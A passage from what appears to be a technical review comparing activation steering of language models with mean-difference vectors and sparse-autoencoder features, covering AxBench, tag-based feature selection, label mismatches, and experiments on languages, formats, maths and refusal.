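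In one example of steering political speech, the plain vector was supposed to make the model's response to a complaint about Barack Obama more left-leaning. Instead, the model wrote repeatedly about how happy and grateful it was. The vector may have encoded sentiment as well as politics because the positive texts were more cheerful than the negative ones, but a single garbled output could have other causes.

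Zhao and colleagues also amplified features outside the top $k$. Steering usually got worse, as expected if those features are mostly noise, but sometimes it didn't. They suggest that the concept's features are spread across the dictionary and that some fell outside the top $k$.

### Learning from differences between texts

Other methods try to remove confounds by comparing more than two sets of texts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses several classes of text and measures how far the target class lies from the average of all the class means. It then suppresses directions in which the other classes vary too. If texts of every class vary in length, this should remove much of the length component. The method can't remove a confound found only in the target class.

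In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired texts instead of on the activations themselves. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same in both, so they cancel, leaving three concepts to explain the difference. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each difference from as few concepts as possible, without labels for which concepts changed. Its encoder has no ReLU, so a concept can decrease as well as increase. Because it trains on differences, it avoids the problem with constant components that Mayne and colleagues found.

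Hiramatsu and colleagues build on this idea to decompose steering vectors. They match each token's activation from the positive texts with its nearest neighbour from the negative texts, train an SAE on the differences, and steer with each resulting direction to see what it does.

Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers each concept's direction, up to its scale and sign, under certain assumptions. The model has to represent concepts linearly, and the number of concepts that vary can't exceed the number of dimensions. Most importantly, for any two concepts, the data has to include a pair of examples in which the first changes and the second stays the same, and another pair in which the reverse happens.

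An ordinary contrast set with a confound violates that last assumption. If the pessimistic text is longer in every pair, pessimism and length always change together, and there is no way to tell from the differences which part belongs to which. Adding pairs in which only the length changes would let the autoencoder separate them. A researcher with such pairs could also estimate the length direction by averaging and remove it from the pessimism vector without an autoencoder, but would first have to suspect that length was the problem.

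## The view that feature choice and tuning explain the gap

To steer with an SAE, a researcher has to pick one feature out of thousands and decide how strongly to apply it. A feature that seems to match the concept may have no effect on the output, and a good feature may look useless at the wrong strength. On this view, SAE features have done badly in comparisons mostly because researchers chose them carelessly, and much of the apparent divide between concepts would disappear if they chose better.

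The argument is largely about AxBench, the benchmark on which SAE features came out behind mean-difference vectors.

### What AxBench measured

Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with short labels. A language model writes each label after reading texts on which the feature fires. Every concept therefore came with a feature that was supposed to represent it, and they steered with that feature. If a label is wrong, the SAE is at a disadvantage, because its feature doesn't represent the concept, while the mean-difference vector comes from texts written specifically for it.

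They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. The table shows the average harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, out of a maximum of 2.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
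| Trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, also steers along one direction per concept, but it trains that direction to make the model produce the positive texts.

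Mean-difference vectors and SAE features both score very low on AxBench. The lowest score above zero is 1, given when all three ratings are 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six scored above zero. For mean-difference vectors, the limit is about one in four. The two methods were also nearly tied at the later layer of each model. AxBench is therefore better evidence that both usually fail on these concepts than that one is much better than the other.

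The trained direction's results give some support to the view that the choice of direction explains the gap. On the same concepts and layers, it scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference vector and more than three times as high as the SAE feature. So many of these concepts have a direction that steers reasonably well, but it can't be found by averaging activations or choosing an SAE feature by its label, at least as these methods were applied here.

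### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. It scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Mean-difference vectors did best, averaging 0.942, while the labelled SAE features averaged 0.695.

Poor labels explain most of that failure. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used whichever feature best separated the training texts, the SAE's detection score rose to 0.917, but its steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes had a higher detection score, 0.940, and a lower steering score, 0.098.

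Wu and colleagues found features that respond to the concept much better, but steering didn't improve. This counts against the simplest version of the view, in which researchers only need to find the feature that responds to the concept. Wu and colleagues partly blame the quality of the labels, which seems right for detection. For steering, Arad and colleagues' distinction between input and output features suggests that researchers need to choose features by their effect on the output.

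### Starting from tags instead of labels

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench treated SAEs unfairly, and they replaced both the labels and the procedure for choosing features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and used the tags that users give their own posts as labels. A post about baseball, for example, might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". The task is to find features that match these tags.

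For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fires. The feature predicts the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. Let $TP$ be the number of tagged posts above the threshold, $FP$ the number of untagged posts above it, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts below it. The usual way to score such predictions is $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, which rewards features that fire on most tagged posts and few others. But this score depends on how common the tag is, which makes it hard to compare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen used a calibrated version:

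$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, which they set to 0.001 for every tag. They chose the threshold that gave the highest score.

To see what the calibration does, suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag. Feature A passes the threshold on 90 tagged posts and 50 untagged ones, while feature B passes it on 60 tagged posts and 2 untagged ones. Their ordinary $F_1$ scores are almost equal, at 0.75 for A and 0.74 for B. With $\pi_0 = 0.001$, $w$ is about 10, so each false alarm counts about ten times, and the calibrated scores are 0.26 for A and 0.67 for B.

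Users often leave out tags for side topics, so some of the false alarms are not mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen still punish false alarms this severely because the penalty favours high thresholds. With a high threshold, a post counts only if the feature fires on much of it, which is more likely when the topic is central to the post.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They steered with each remaining feature by clamping it to 20 values between 100 and 575, and had the model respond to 20 instructions at each value. To choose a strength for each feature without scoring it on the same responses, they repeatedly picked the strength on three quarters of the instructions and scored it on the rest.

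On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering worked much better than in AxBench at both layer 17 and layer 32. Tags from several forums gave average scores of around 0.6, similar to AxBench's LoRA results, while SAE features scored 0.14 to 0.19 in the original benchmark. Prompting still scored higher than SAE steering. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the method by hand using layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the good results at layer 17, which they did not tune on, are reassuring.

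In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned a decent score of 1.5. When steered with a "China" feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That response got full marks for the concept but zero overall because it ignored the question. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it over prompting for practical use.

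### How much came from selection and how much from tuning

Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long description of a pattern in text. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between features and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed. Their argument is reasonable, but the rating can't go above 2, so easier concepts alone would narrow the gap if prompting was already close to the maximum.

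Their ablations, which removed parts of the method one at a time, give more evidence about selection. Dropping the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly, and using SAEs with more active features per token made little difference. The most informative test kept Neuronpedia's original labels and compared the features their method had selected with randomly chosen features. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter, so some of the improvement comes from the features themselves and not from their new labels.

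The topic's popularity may be the deciding factor. An earlier version of the method, which used the ordinary $F_1$ score, did poorly at first but well later. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect it improved because they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50. They speculate that an SAE is more likely to learn a feature for a topic that is common in its training data. If so, the higher minimum removes tags for which no good feature exists.

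Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run their method without per-feature tuning, so we don't know how much the tuning contributed. They present it as a departure from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues, who wrote the AxBench paper, describe choosing the best strength separately for each concept. If that's right, the two teams differed only in how carefully they tuned. Wu and colleagues chose each strength from responses to five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen used responses to fifteen, which should make a bad choice less likely.

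Indirect evidence also suggests that tuning added little. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels and got results close to those in AxBench. If they tuned these features the same way as the others, better tuning did not make randomly chosen features steer much better.

Tuning can still ruin a comparison when the range of steering strengths is wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual stream vector in three small models at the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A steering vector of length 100 is therefore about 6% of the average activation length in Qwen3 1.7B but almost three times the average in Llama 3.1 8B.

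This could explain why Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with their method, a failure that would otherwise count heavily against the rebuttal. They mention no separate range of strengths for Llama, and if they used the same values as on Gemma, even the lowest may have been far too strong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did steer the same model with an SAE feature, at a strength of 10. The feature's AI-capabilities vocabulary appeared in 50–80% of responses to unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe, and 83% of the responses had no obvious repetition. However, they used a different SAE, trained on the instruction-tuned model, so the strength may not be the only reason they succeeded.

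### Interpretability is a weak guide

If labels and detection scores are poor guides to steering, researchers might do better to choose SAEs whose features are easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on their 90 SAEs, which covered five designs and six levels of sparsity on three models. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then scored the feature's interpretability by how accurately the model could use that description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's ratings on 100 features from each SAE.

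They compared the SAEs two at a time, for 4,005 pairs in all, and asked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. That percentage follows from a Kendall's rank coefficient of 0.298, which, if there are no ties, is the share of pairs where the more interpretable SAE steered better minus the share where it steered worse.

The relationship between interpretability and steering was strongest for the sparsest SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token and −0.22 with about 520, though each figure comes from only 15 SAEs. Interpretability is therefore more informative about how well sparse SAEs steer, but this doesn't mean that they steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen contrast this result with their finding that sparsity hardly matters for steering, but both could be true.

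Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most change the model's confidence in its next word, and repeated the comparison. The coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability does not predict steering performance once a researcher has selected effective features. Noise may account for some of the fall, because the new steering scores are based on fewer features per SAE and on the best of several subsets, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

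These results suggest that building more interpretable SAEs is an inefficient way to improve steering. But they compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether, within one dictionary, the features with the most accurate descriptions are the best ones to steer with.

The filters that do improve steering aren't consistent either. Wang and colleagues' filter, which uses the change in confidence, did better than the output score on average, but which filter did better depended on the type of SAE. With a gated SAE on Gemma 2 9B, features chosen by output score averaged 0.389 and those chosen by the change in confidence averaged 0.143. With a standard ReLU SAE, the output score averaged 0.177 and the change in confidence 0.393. A researcher who tried one filter on one SAE could easily draw the wrong conclusion about SAE steering in general.

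### A label may describe only when a feature fires

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength and seeing whether the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this test is too narrow. They varied the strength in both directions, steered with several features together, and compared the results with those from steering with random directions.

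One feature of Qwen3 1.7B fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". If amplifying the feature caused disclaimers, they should become more common as the strength increases. The table shows how often they appeared in the model's answers to questions about its own nature, with 96 answers at each strength.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
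|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering the feature in either direction made disclaimers rarer, even though the feature fires on them. At +500, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation and pondering the nature of thought.

Much of this text was poor, however. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. This feature doesn't count as a genuine switch from one style to another under a rule that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set in advance. A standard check for broken text had flagged none of the answers at +500, because it detects single words repeated many times in a row but misses recycled phrases. Researchers who relied on such checks in other studies may have unknowingly chosen strengths that are too high.

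A feature of Gemma 2 2B with a similar label gives a cleaner example. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as a researcher would expect from the label. But it also made the model speak as "we", which a researcher would not expect from the label. The share of answers in this voice rose from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as normal.

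These examples show that a label can be badly misleading about steering, but it isn't clear how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features of Qwen that ranked highest for this kind of text and found no other coherent switch. They attribute this to Qwen's text having already degraded at the strengths where its style changed.

A more common problem may be that a feature produces output close to its label but not an exact match, like the tourism feature that Liu, Li and colleagues found promoting particular destinations. In Jørgensen and Hansen's results, the model wrote about a hungry horse when steered with a "cavalry" feature and wrote a comment in Spanish when steered with a "Spain" feature. The judge gave both responses zero for the concept. Danish students in a small trial tended to be more generous than the judge on some of the ratings. A strict judge may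 lower the scores of SAE features more than those of mean-difference vectors, since researchers build a mean-difference vector from texts about the exact concept that the judge looks for.

Steering with one feature at a time can also miss what a feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they subtracted all three, the recipe kept its layout, but in 4 of 12 cases codes such as "Vc. 100+" replaced some of the content. Random directions that changed the activation's length and angle by the same amount produced such codes in 2 of 400 recipes. Five other sets of three features never produced them, though they damaged the text in other ways.

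So two pushes of the same size can do very different amounts and kinds of damage, depending on their direction. That supports Jørgensen and Hansen's decision to tune each feature separately, even if the separate tuning isn't what raised their scores.

### Steering towards a concept chosen in advance

Researchers can find SAE features that steer well if they select carefully. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on which ones had good SAE features. An SAE with 131,000 features and a forum with 200 tags would give about 26 million possible feature-tag pairs, of which they kept 50. If "baseball" had no good feature, they left it out, which isn't an option for a researcher who wants to steer towards baseball.

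Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher wants to steer towards 100 concepts. The SAE has a good feature for 20 of them, with an average score of 0.6, and the features for the other 80 average 0.05. A method that keeps only the 20 will report 0.6. The average over all 100 is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.6 + 80 \times 0.05}{100} = 0.16$$

which is about what AxBench found. The two results could therefore both be correct descriptions of the same SAE.

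Liu, Li and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they used AxBench's 500 concepts and recorded what share of them the filter kept at each level of strictness. Without a filter, SAEs scored an average of 0.140 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The filter raised this by 23.2%, averaged over all levels of strictness, to about 0.17. Mean-difference vectors scored 0.178 at the same layer in AxBench without dropping any concepts. The two figures come from different runs, but for these concepts, discarding the worst features seems only to bring SAEs level with mean-difference vectors.

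Liu, Li and colleagues only chose which of AxBench's features to keep, and didn't look for a better feature for each concept. A stronger test would fix the concepts first, search the whole dictionary for features that produce them, and count every concept in the score, including those for which the search fails. In their work on neighbouring features, Liu and colleagues did part of this for a few fixed tasks and found better sets of features than the top-ranked ones. But these sets contained around a hundred features, so the result doesn't show that a good single feature existed.

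A fair test would also need mean-difference vectors for the same concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't build any for their tags. These vectors may do better on easy topics with plenty of examples, and they also benefit from tuning, such as a search over layers. Nearly all the tags in their examples are topics, such as dinosaurs, posters and Formula 1. Even if SAE features steer these as well as fine-tuning does, that would fit the idea that features suit narrow concepts, and it leaves open whether careful feature selection would work for pessimism or sycophancy.

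How often a concept chosen in advance has a usable feature depends on how many concepts the features cover between them. The clearest count comes from an image model. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CLIP, which matches images with text. They set one feature to a very high value throughout an image and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes in probability. If a feature moves all of the probability onto $n$ words in equal parts, the score is approximately

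$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

so it is close to 1 when a feature makes CLIP see one thing everywhere, and 0.1 when the probability is spread over ten words.

Joseph and colleagues examined 12,000 features at layer 11, and 1,322 of them (11%) scored above 0.1. About 100 were what they call perfectly steerable, meaning that all of the probability went to a single concept. One made CLIP classify every image as a dragon. The remaining features either did very little or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these features need to act together with others, that the push may have been too far outside the normal range, or that the vocabulary had no word for what the feature represents.

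These proportions may not carry over to language models. CLIP doesn't have to write fluent text, so Joseph and colleagues could steer as strongly as they liked. The score also doesn't measure whether the result makes sense, so a feature that split the probability between "carrot" and "organization" would get 0.5.

Their comparison with neurons is more relevant to a concept chosen in advance, because it counts words instead of features. They sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons at the same layer. The neurons could steer CLIP towards about 50 of the 5,000 words, and the features towards about 550. SAEs offer many more usable concepts than neurons, and the full dictionary would presumably reach more words than a quarter of it. But for almost 90% of the words, none of the sampled features worked, so choosing among them more carefully would not have helped.

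## Which method wins for which kind of concept

Existing comparisons don't show averaging winning consistently on some kinds of concept and SAE features on others, as they would if the kind of concept decided which method works. The better method differs even between writing in lower case and writing in capitals, which are about equally broad.

Few experiments test both methods on the same concept. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compares them on output formats, languages and maths problems, and a 2026 experiment on three models compares them on switching from English to Mandarin. The other results in the table come from SAE features alone. The Eiffel Tower experiment was an attempt to make Llama obsessed with the landmark. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) amplifies a refusal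 feature. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) steers towards 17 concepts with features that experts or AI agents chose.

| Concept | Model | Method | How the strength was set | Score | Side effects | Both methods tuned equally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE feature | Search on 50 prompts | 0.44 out of 2 (prompting: 1.67) | Fluency 0.78 out of 2 (prompting: 1.55) | No mean difference |
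| English to Mandarin | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B | Both | Same range for both | Mean difference takes effect at much smaller strengths | Not measured | Yes, but without selecting SAE features for Mandarin output |
| Ten languages | Gemma 2 9B | Both | Fixed: 2 for mean difference, 200 for SAE | About equal | Not reported | Apparently not |
| JSON format | Gemma 2 9B | Both | As above | Mean difference 97.6%, SAE 43.9% | Not reported | Apparently not |
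| Lower case | Gemma 2 9B | Both | As above | Mean difference 95.6%, SAE 92.2% | Not reported | Apparently not |
| Capitals | Gemma 2 9B | Both | As above | Mean difference 65.5%, SAE 81.6% | Not reported | Apparently not |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2 2B | Both | Decay tuned for SAE | Mean difference 13.0%, SAE 18.9% | Repetition without decay | No |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2 9B | Both | Decay tuned for SAE | Mean difference 58.7%, SAE 52.2% | Not reported | No |
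| Refusal | Phi-3 Mini | SAE feature | Search on 250 questions | Refuses 90.7% of harmful prompts, up from 58.3% | Refuses 40.6% of safe prompts, up from 6.0% | No mean difference |
| 17 concepts | Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Fixed for experts' features, five prompts for others | 57.8 out of 100 for experts' features, at most 31.5 for agents' | 21–32% of outputs broken with agents' features | No mean difference |

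Each row has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. AxBench tuned both methods the same way, but its averages cover all 500 concepts together.

### Landmarks

Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude's Golden Gate feature to ten times its highest observed activation. The same multiple didn't work in the Eiffel Tower experiment, which used a feature from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. That feature's highest observed activation was 4.77, so ten times that would be about 48, but strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish. The best strength was about twice the observed maximum. It is unclear why a much higher multiple worked in Claude.

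The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower clearly at 11 but not at 8. Apart from clamping, lowering the sampling temperature and mildly penalizing repeated words helped by making the text more fluent. These settings are not specific to SAEs, so a fair comparison would have to use them for mean-difference vectors too.

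Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers was only slightly better than steering with one. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, but the concept rating fell slightly. Liu and colleagues got better steering by adding neighbouring features, but their tasks were broad, such as sentiment, where each feature may cover only part of the concept. The Eiffel Tower features all respond to the same landmark, so they may be largely redundant. That would fit the idea that a landmark needs only one feature while a broad concept needs many. The search may also have missed a better combination, since it had to set eight strengths using very noisy scores.

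Neither experiment included a mean-difference vector, so they don't show which method wins for landmarks. The closest evidence for averaging comes from Davarmanesh and colleagues, who could make a model express love for a particular place 77% of the time, but loving a place is an attitude and not just a topic.

### Languages

The Mandarin experiment measured how sensitive a model is to pushes in different directions. The researchers averaged the model's activations over 30 English prompts and over their Mandarin equivalents, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then rotated the activations of new English prompts towards this direction, keeping the length of the activation vectors fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. They repeated this with SAE directions and random directions.

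Small rotations in most directions had little effect, presumably because later layers suppress them. The mean-difference direction took effect at much smaller angles, while SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. The researchers found the same pattern when switching from Python to Haskell and from male to female, and when measuring changes in the output probabilities instead of the activations. On Qwen3 1.7B, a rotation of about 20 degrees along the mean difference made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

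This result is serious evidence against treating SAE directions as special, but weaker evidence about which method steers better. The researchers built the mean difference to produce Mandarin, but chose SAE features by how strongly the features fired. In the main test, they used the features most active on the English prompt, and there is no particular reason to expect those to produce Mandarin. Features that fire strongly on Mandarin text gave similar results, but some of those may respond to the topic or punctuation rather than the language. The researchers also intervened very early, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama, whereas Arad and colleagues found that features with a strong influence on the output are mostly in the last third of the network.

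Tan and colleagues show how much the choice of feature matters. They asked ten AI agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best one for a concept, then steered Gemma 2 9B with each agent's choice. A judge rated how strongly the output showed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. The steering score is the gain in rating over the unsteered model or a random direction, whichever rated higher, as a percentage of the maximum rating.

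For Portuguese, the agents chose six different features in one set of runs. Three scored between 84 and 89, and the other three scored zero. The three that worked had fired on all eight Portuguese test sentences, while each of the three that failed had missed at least one. That may be a coincidence with so few features, but checking whether a feature fires on every test sentence takes little effort.

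The best of the six features fired quite weakly on Portuguese text, ranking about 643rd in the dictionary on average, compared with 13th for the feature the experts had chosen. It still steered slightly better (88.75 against 85). Testing only the strongest features, as in the Mandarin experiment, would have missed it.

Xie's comparison is the most direct one for languages. On ten languages, including Arabic, German, Swahili and Thai, a single SAE feature did about as well as a mean-difference vector in most cases. So SAE features can match mean-difference vectors for languages, at least when the researcher selects the feature with the language in mind.

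### Formats

Xie built each mean-difference vector from prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in lower case. To choose an SAE feature, Xie took the five strongest features at the end of the prompts with the instruction, removed any that were also in the top five without it, and tried the rest. The removal step matters because a few features, such as one for programming requests, ranked near the top for almost every prompt, and steering with them did not help with JSON.

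Averaging won by a wide margin on JSON. It also won on lower case, but Xie's test sets had only 80 to 90 prompts, so that gap amounts to about three responses. On capitals, the SAE feature won by about 14 responses and also beat a written instruction, which scored 70.1%.

The kind of concept doesn't easily explain these results. Lower case and capitals are equally broad, and both affect every word of the answer. They differ in which features happened to be available. The best feature for capitals has a label about rules and restrictions in user agreements, which makes some sense because legal documents often contain passages in capitals. A feature with a label about audio production scored 91.1% on lower case, for no obvious reason. For JSON, three features had suitable labels, but they scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%.

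The SAE method failed completely on a fourth task, making the model include a particular word. The strongest features were almost the same with and without the instruction, so the method had none to select. This is probably because the instruction names a different word each time. Xie cites earlier work in which averaging had some success on this task, but didn't compare the methods directly.

Unequal tuning could explain some of these gaps. The strengths of 2 and 200 aren't directly comparable, because a mean-difference vector keeps its own length, while decoder directions usually have a length of 1. But Xie reports trying different strengths only for SAE features and only on maths, so either method might have done better on formats at a different strength.

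### Maths problems and the first word

For maths, Xie made the SAE push fade as the model writes. At token $t$, counting from zero, the strength is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the steering strength is 400 on the first token, 119 on the second, 50 on the third and about 3 on the ninth. A constant strength of 600 made Gemma 2 2B write "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 avoided this collapse but was less accurate than the decaying strength, which starts the model on an explanation and then has little effect on later tokens.

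SAE features beat mean-difference vectors in seven of eight comparisons, covering four sets of problems on two models. The exception was GSM8K on the larger model. Most of the steering effect comes from the first word of the answer, so these results are not strong evidence that SAE features suit reasoning. On GSM8K, the mean-difference vector made Gemma 2 9B begin with "First" and scored 58.7%, and simply starting the answer with "First" scored 58.2%. The SAE feature scored 52.2%, and starting with "to" scored 51.6%.

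The same pattern holds on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems where the methods differ most. The mean-difference vector lowered the larger model's accuracy from 64.7% to 56.0%, and the opening word "First" lowered it to 57.4%. The SAE feature raised it to 70.8%, and the opening word "to" raised it to 68.3%. Xie's experiment therefore mainly compares opening words. A slightly different contrast set might have produced a vector for "Since" or "to" and reversed the result.

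The SAE feature also had an advantage in tuning. Its scores on the larger model use whichever decay exponent worked better on each test (3 for GSM8K and 4 for SVAMP), and Xie doesn't describe a similar choice for the mean-difference vector. Eight worked examples in the prompt beat both methods on every set of problems, scoring 69.7% on GSM8K with the larger model.

### Refusal

O'Brien and colleagues found their refusal feature with a single prompt. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and identified fewer than 100 features that were active while it refused. They clamped candidates to a high value and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals on other harmful requests.

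The feature worked well on many kinds of harmful prompts, but it also damaged the model. Clamping it to 10 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.8% to 58.6%. Clamping it to 12 raised refusals of harmful prompts to 96.0% but lowered MMLU accuracy to 36.0%, where guessing would give 25%. The drop came from wrong answers rather than refusals, and the model strongly favored answer C.

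O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than amplifying one for refusal. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered MMLU accuracy by about nine points.

A safety instruction in the prompt was much less effective than the feature on the main set of harmful requests, raising refusals only to 69.5%, but it left MMLU accuracy at 68.0%. Attacks that build up over several turns succeeded slightly less often with the instruction (29.4%) than with the feature at its stronger setting (32.6%).

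We can't tell from this whether averaging would have done less damage. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering along a refusal direction built from contrasting prompts also lowered general performance. The damage may therefore come from steering constantly on every prompt, whatever the direction.

### SAE scores by category

Tan and colleagues' benchmark covers the widest range of concepts, in four categories. Averaged over the ten agents, the steering scores were 34 for professional topics, 32 for everyday topics, 24 for specialised reports and 17 for languages.

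The SAE dictionary contains excellent Portuguese features, but several agents failed to find them, so the category averages don't show that SAE features are bad at languages. The averages mix how well a concept can be steered with how hard it is to find the right feature. Breaking down the scores of the experts' features by category would have helped separate the two, but Tan and colleagues don't do this.

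The experts' features aren't an upper limit either. For property listings, the expert feature raised the judge's rating by 39% of the maximum, while two features that agents found raised it by 90% and 94%. But those two also produced broken text in 32.5% and 52.5% of outputs. The steering score doesn't account for broken text, so the feature that produced more of it scored higher. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent this by first testing each strength on five prompts, but five were evidently too few.

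### Closer designs in other kinds of model

No published study seems to compare both methods on several kinds of concept with equal tuning, though some experiments outside language models come close in some respects.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers robot-control models and searches for the best strength separately for each method, deliberately covering a wider range for the SAE method. However, the SAE vector combines every feature that passes two filters, so it resembles a cleaned-up mean difference more than a single feature. The SAE comparison also leaves out tasks on which the SAE reconstructs activations poorly.

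In the image experiments in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a mean-difference direction barely changed its target feature and affected other features about as much. SAE steering was much more selective, but the target was a learned visual feature, which seems to give the SAE method a built-in advantage.

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) varied the number of SAE features used to steer a music generator. The number mattered a lot for piano and the singer's gender, but hardly at all for mood and tempo. If broad concepts needed many features and narrow ones needed few, mood should be more sensitive to the number than piano. Music models may well organise concepts differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on intuition about how broad a concept is.

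### An experiment that would decide the matter

In a decisive experiment, researchers would choose the concepts before looking at the SAE. They might choose 200, divided equally among named entities, topics, formats and dispositions, with half of each group common in the SAE's training text and half rare. Broad concepts also tend to be common, so researchers who ignored frequency could easily mistake its effect for that of breadth. They would also need a measure of breadth, such as the share of unrelated prompts whose answers could naturally show the concept.

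Both methods would then get the same number of trial runs per concept. With 60 runs per method, a researcher could test mean-difference vectors from four layers and three token positions at five strengths, and three SAE features from each of the same layers at the same strengths. The strengths should be fractions of the typical activation length at each layer. Both methods should use plain addition, so that only the direction differs. The researcher should use the same contrast set to build the vectors and to choose the features. Concepts with no usable feature would stay in the comparison.

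Every score would need a fluency measurement beside it. A good starting point is the test Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use to check whether a feature switches the model from one style to another. They accept a steering strength only if fewer than 10% of outputs degenerate and the unsteered model doesn't assign the text too low a probability. Researchers could use one set of prompts to pick the strength with the largest effect that passes such a test, then measure effect, fluency and general knowledge on another set. They could also steer with random directions of the same length to see how much damage any push of that size does.

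For each concept, let $D$ be the mean-difference vector's score minus the SAE feature's score on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The question is whether $D$ is larger for dispositions than for named entities. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group of 50, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{50} + \frac{0.4^2}{50}} = 0.08$$

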